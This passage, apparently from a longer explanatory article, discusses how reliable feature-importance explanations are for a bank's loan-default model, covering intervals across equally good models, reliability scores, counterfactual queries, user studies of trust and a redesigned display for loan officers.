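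$$\left[\min_f \Phi_j(f) - \tau_j - \alpha,\ \max_f \Phi_j(f) + \tau_j + \alpha\right]$$

where $f$ runs over the larger set, $\Phi_j(f)$ is the importance of feature $j$ to model $f$, and $\alpha$ allows for sampling error. The term $\tau_j$ limits how much the feature's importance to a group's model can differ between that group and everybody else.

The best model of the FICO data was 71% accurate. When Donnelly and colleagues admitted models with 68% accuracy, the set included one that didn't use the purchased risk score, even with $\tau_j$ at zero. This shows that the data can't rule out replacing the score with more understandable features. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that such features could easily replace it, but the calculation doesn't establish that, because nobody collected a new feature and tried it.

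The analyst has to supply both the error limit and $\tau_j$, because both concern information missing from the data. In tests on four datasets, the intervals contained the right answer at least 80% of the time, which was the target. However, the researchers had created the hidden feature and gave the method the true limits. They also used at most eight features and very small trees to keep the calculation manageable. A bank could still use the method as a sensitivity check and report how strong a missing feature would have to be before the purchased score might become unnecessary.

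### Intervals from retraining

An interval from retraining shows only how much the chart would change if the developers repeated their own procedure. They draw a new sample of training records, retrain the model and recalculate the scores, perhaps 100 times, then report the range of the middle 95 values for each feature. This takes about 100 times as long as training one model, which is still quick for a logistic regression but slow for a large neural network.

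An error bar on an importance chart can also show the uncertainty from having a limited number of test cases. Suppose that shuffling late payments spoils 46 correct predictions and corrects 10 wrong ones, a net loss of 36 in 400 test cases, which gives a score of 0.09. With the model fixed, the 95% margin is about 0.036, so the range is about 0.05 to 0.13. If shuffling years in the current job spoils 10 predictions and corrects 6, the score is 0.01 with a margin of 0.02. The officer can be sure that the model uses this feature, because some predictions changed, but not that using it makes the model more accurate. The chart should therefore state whether its error bars come from repeating the shuffling, resampling the test cases or retraining the model.

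A narrow interval can make an importance score look more certain than it is. If the developers change only the random seed and the training involves no randomness, as with XGBoost's default settings, the interval has zero width. Resampling the records doesn't always help either. A linear model whose training penalises large weights will divide the weight equally between the two identical incomes every time. Each income's importance will stay near 0.5, even though equally good models give it 0 or 2.

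A chart may also change when the applicant's details change slightly. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) measures this by making altered copies of a case that still resemble real data, explaining the prediction for each copy, and averaging how closely those explanations match the original case's explanation. The paper tests this score, which runs from 0 to 1, on neural networks for eight tabular datasets. Computing it requires many runs of the explanation method but no retraining. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. If the bank's model treats applicants differently above and below an income of 30,000, a faithful chart should change at that point.

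### A reliability score for one applicant

Intervals and ranges usually describe a global chart. For a single prediction, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* responds to its "explanation lottery" with a reliability score. The developers take $k$ models that make the same prediction for the applicant, calculate each one's SHAP values, and average the rank correlation $\rho$ over all pairs of models:

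$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(\phi_i(x), \phi_j(x)\bigr)$$

The study tested the score by calculating it from four models and comparing their explanations with those of a fifth, held-out model. When the score was above 0.7, the explanations agreed with the fifth model's in 89.2% of cases. When it was below 0.5, they agreed in 34.1%, which the study calls barely above chance. The study recommends reporting an explanation if its score is above 0.7 and marking it as tentative if the score is between 0.5 and 0.7. Below 0.5, it recommends not treating any single model's explanation as definitive.

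The study set these thresholds and checked them on the same datasets, so the percentages may be lower elsewhere. The score also requires several trained models, which many banks won't have kept, and it is defined only when all the models make the same prediction. If good models make different predictions about whether an applicant will repay, the officer needs to know that before she looks at any chart.

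The choice of models can change the score a lot. In the study, tree-based models agreed with one another more than with logistic regression. At the study's average correlations, four tree-based models and a logistic regression would score about 0.57. Without the logistic regression the score would rise to 0.68, and with five identical copies of one model it would be 1. The officer's own chart would be the same in each case.

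An average can also hide the disagreement that matters most to the officer, which is between the bank's model and the others. Suppose four models rank the features identically, while the bank's model has a correlation of only 0.3 with each of them. Six of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and four have 0.3, so the score is 0.72 and the officer's chart passes as reliable, although its ranking differs from the other four. The developers could avoid this by reporting the average correlation between the bank's model and the others, which here is 0.3.

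### Asking the model directly

To find out how the prediction depends on a detail, the officer can change that detail and run the model again. In the earlier worked example, this would have shown immediately that removing the late payments doubled the predicted chance of repayment, which their SHAP value did not reveal. Google's What-If Tool is one program for exploring a model this way. If the bank's software gives the officer access to the model, each test takes almost no effort, and she gets the answer directly from the model rather than through an explanation method.

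The user can still ask a different question from the one she has in mind. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and debts of 15,000 has a debt ratio of 0.50. If the user changes the income to 40,000 but the software doesn't update the ratio, the model will predict for an applicant whose debts have also risen to 20,000. If the debts stay the same, the ratio should fall to 0.375.

A query also describes only one change to one applicant. Participants in Chromik and colleagues' study could make up applicants and see the model's predictions, yet they still got most of the test questions wrong. The officer might do better with a few ready-made queries for each case. None of these queries would show how a pay rise would affect the applicant's actual chance of repaying.

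For some applicants, it may be better to show no importance chart. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding it when the model has seen too few similar cases. When there are many similar cases but their outcomes are mixed, the paper proposes showing a counterfactual instead: the most similar person in the training data with a different outcome. In the paper's experiments, importance scores were less stable for these borderline cases, while the counterfactuals were closer to the case being explained.

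The bank would need a model, or a group of models, that can estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately, and those estimates can be wrong. The most similar borrower may also differ from the applicant in age or another feature the applicant can't change. Zhu and colleagues assumed for simplicity that every feature could change.

### Several methods side by side

An officer who sees only SHAP or only LIME won't know if the two conflict. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a display of SHAP values calculated in two ways beside LIME scores, with a count of the if-then rules that involve each range of a feature's values. In a test on a random forest trained on the German credit data, all the methods linked savings below 100 marks with bad credit risk. For the feature "other instalment plans", the three sets of importance scores agreed, but the rules indicated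 the opposite.

Some of these conflicts arise because the display counts the rules in which each feature appears. A feature may appear in many rules deep inside the trees, which few applicants reach, and so have a high count but little effect on predictions. Some of the agreement is also to be expected, because two of the methods estimate Shapley values.

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues warn that agreement "does not mean that the model is correct, fair, or causally valid". They take it only as a sign that the methods give compatible descriptions of the model. Compatible descriptions can still be unfaithful, since the attack that Rawal and colleagues repeated could fool SHAP and LIME together. A conflict is more informative for the officer, because it shows that she shouldn't repeat either chart's reasons until somebody has worked out what each method measures.

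The display takes little computing power to produce, but it takes effort to read. Three specialists tried it on weather data. All agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but two were unsure whether they understood why the model had made its prediction. The meteorologist, who knew least about explanation methods, found it hardest to connect the rules with the scores. The trial had no comparison group, and three people's opinions can't show whether the display improves decisions.

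### What happens when people see more

None of the papers that propose importance ranges, partial orders, UNIVERSE, the reliability score and withholding charts report experiments with users. Existing displays of whole Rashomon sets are mostly for specialists. For example, the display in *VAR* (Iin, 2025) plots 152 models as dots to help developers choose among them. Nobody seems to know whether a loan officer would read an importance range of 0.02 to 0.07 correctly or mistake it for the range of effects on her applicant.

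Three user studies come closer to the officer's situation, but none tests the additions directly. In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked 30 people to predict students' grades using LIME and SHAP charts. The researchers edited some charts to match the model's permutation importance and others to contradict it. They don't report telling participants which were which, so the study tests whether people respond to an explanation's quality, not whether labeling the charts helps.

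Participants reported similar trust whether they saw a chart that matched the permutation importance, one that contradicted it, or no chart. They made appropriate decisions more often with either kind of chart than with none, and there was no significant difference between the two kinds. Wang and colleagues call the share of appropriate decisions "behaviour-based trust", though it measures performance more than trust. The participants also had the correct permutation importance, which may have made up for the contradictory charts. Since a faithful local chart can differ from a global one, a chart that contradicted the permutation importance wasn't necessarily wrong about the student.

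In another part of the study, some charts changed greatly after small changes to a student's details. People made fewer appropriate decisions with these unstable charts than with stable ones, but said they trusted both about equally. This is weak evidence because the study had so few participants, but it is a reason to tell users when a chart is unstable, since they may not notice it themselves.

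Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, gave people extra information about reliability, though not about importance scores. Their 196 participants judged programs that recognise handwritten digits. All of them saw accuracy figures, and 100 also saw a map of the images each program was uncertain about, with examples. When these 100 saw two programs with the same accuracy, they put more trust in the one with fewer uncertain images, by about half a standard deviation.

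The map therefore helped people distinguish between two models that accuracy alone could not separate. It is less clear whether they chose well. In this experiment, the model with fewer uncertain images was also the one whose uncertain images looked hard to read, so both clues favoured it. When asked how they chose, 36 people mentioned the number of uncertain images and 29 mentioned whether the labels made sense. A model can report little uncertainty because it is overconfident, so an officer who only counted warnings might prefer a model that issued too few.

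The map didn't make people more trusting or more satisfied with the explanation than accuracy figures alone did. Newen and colleagues describe a difference in mistrust as statistically significant, but its *p*-value of 0.070 is above their own threshold of 0.05.

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) tested question-and-answer descriptions of training data, which covered how the data were collected, whom they described, what they were suited for and what problems they had. In a first study, 16 of 17 people thought such information could affect their trust in a system. In a second, 27 people considered four systems and said the descriptions helped them reflect on the training and mattered most when the stakes were high. Two machine-learning experts in the first study feared that the public wouldn't understand the descriptions, but the non-experts in the second found them clear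 and useful.

Both studies recorded opinions rather than decisions, so they don't show whether people became better at rejecting a bad model. Even so, a description of the data can reveal a problem that no chart or retraining can. If the bank's records include only people it lent to, all its models will share that gap. The description takes little work if the developers kept good notes, but it fails if they leave out what they don't know or would prefer not to say.

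### The loan display, rebuilt

The new first screen might look like this for an applicant with an income of 30,000, debts of 15,000 and two late payments. All the figures are again invented.

| Line on the screen | What it says |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Will default (predicted chance of repaying: 40%) |
| Similar predictions | 84 of the 108 "will default" predictions in the test were right (78%, margin about 8 points) |
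| All predictions | 340 of 400 were right (85%); predicting repayment for everybody would have got 280 right (70%) |
| Training data | Borrowers the bank approved from 2019 to 2023; nobody it refused |
| Other good models | Three others, within one point of the best accuracy, also predict default |
| With no late payments | Predicted chance of repaying: 62% |
| With an income of 40,000 and the same debts | Predicted chance of repaying: 46% |

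The officer can now start from a 78% chance, rather than 85%, that this prediction is right. If the applicant proves that the late payments were the bank's mistake, the predicted chance of repaying rises to 62% and the model no longer predicts default. The original bar for late payments showed only that they mattered to the model's predictions in general.

A second screen, mainly for the people who approve the model, would hold the importance chart:

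| Feature | Importance in this model | Range in four good models | Ranks above, in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.11 | Income, loan amount, years in job |
| Debt relative to income | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Loan amount, years in job |
| Income | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.07 | Years in job |
| Loan amount | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Years in job |
| Years in current job | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.01 | None |

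A note below it would say that each score is the drop in accuracy after a feature's values are shuffled, that the scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, and that all four models belong to the same class. The people who approve the model have more time to study a range than an officer with an applicant waiting. They can also send the model back, which the officer usually can't.

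Nobody has tested this display, and more lines may simply give people more to skip, as Spillner and colleagues' participants often did with explanations.

A bank could test the new display by giving officers old applications with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong. One group would see only the predictions, another would see the original display, and a third would see the new one. The bank should count separately how often each group follows correct predictions and how often it rejects wrong ones.

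### Questions for a user with only the original two numbers

An officer who can't change her screen can still put these questions to whoever supplied the model:

- How accurate would it be to predict the same outcome for everybody in the test?
- When the model predicts default, how often is it right?
- Whose records did the developers use, and is this applicant like those people?
- Which method produced the bars, and do they describe this applicant or the model as a whole?
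- Which bars change places in other models that are about as accurate, and did anyone try a different kind of model?
- What does the model predict if I correct this one entry?
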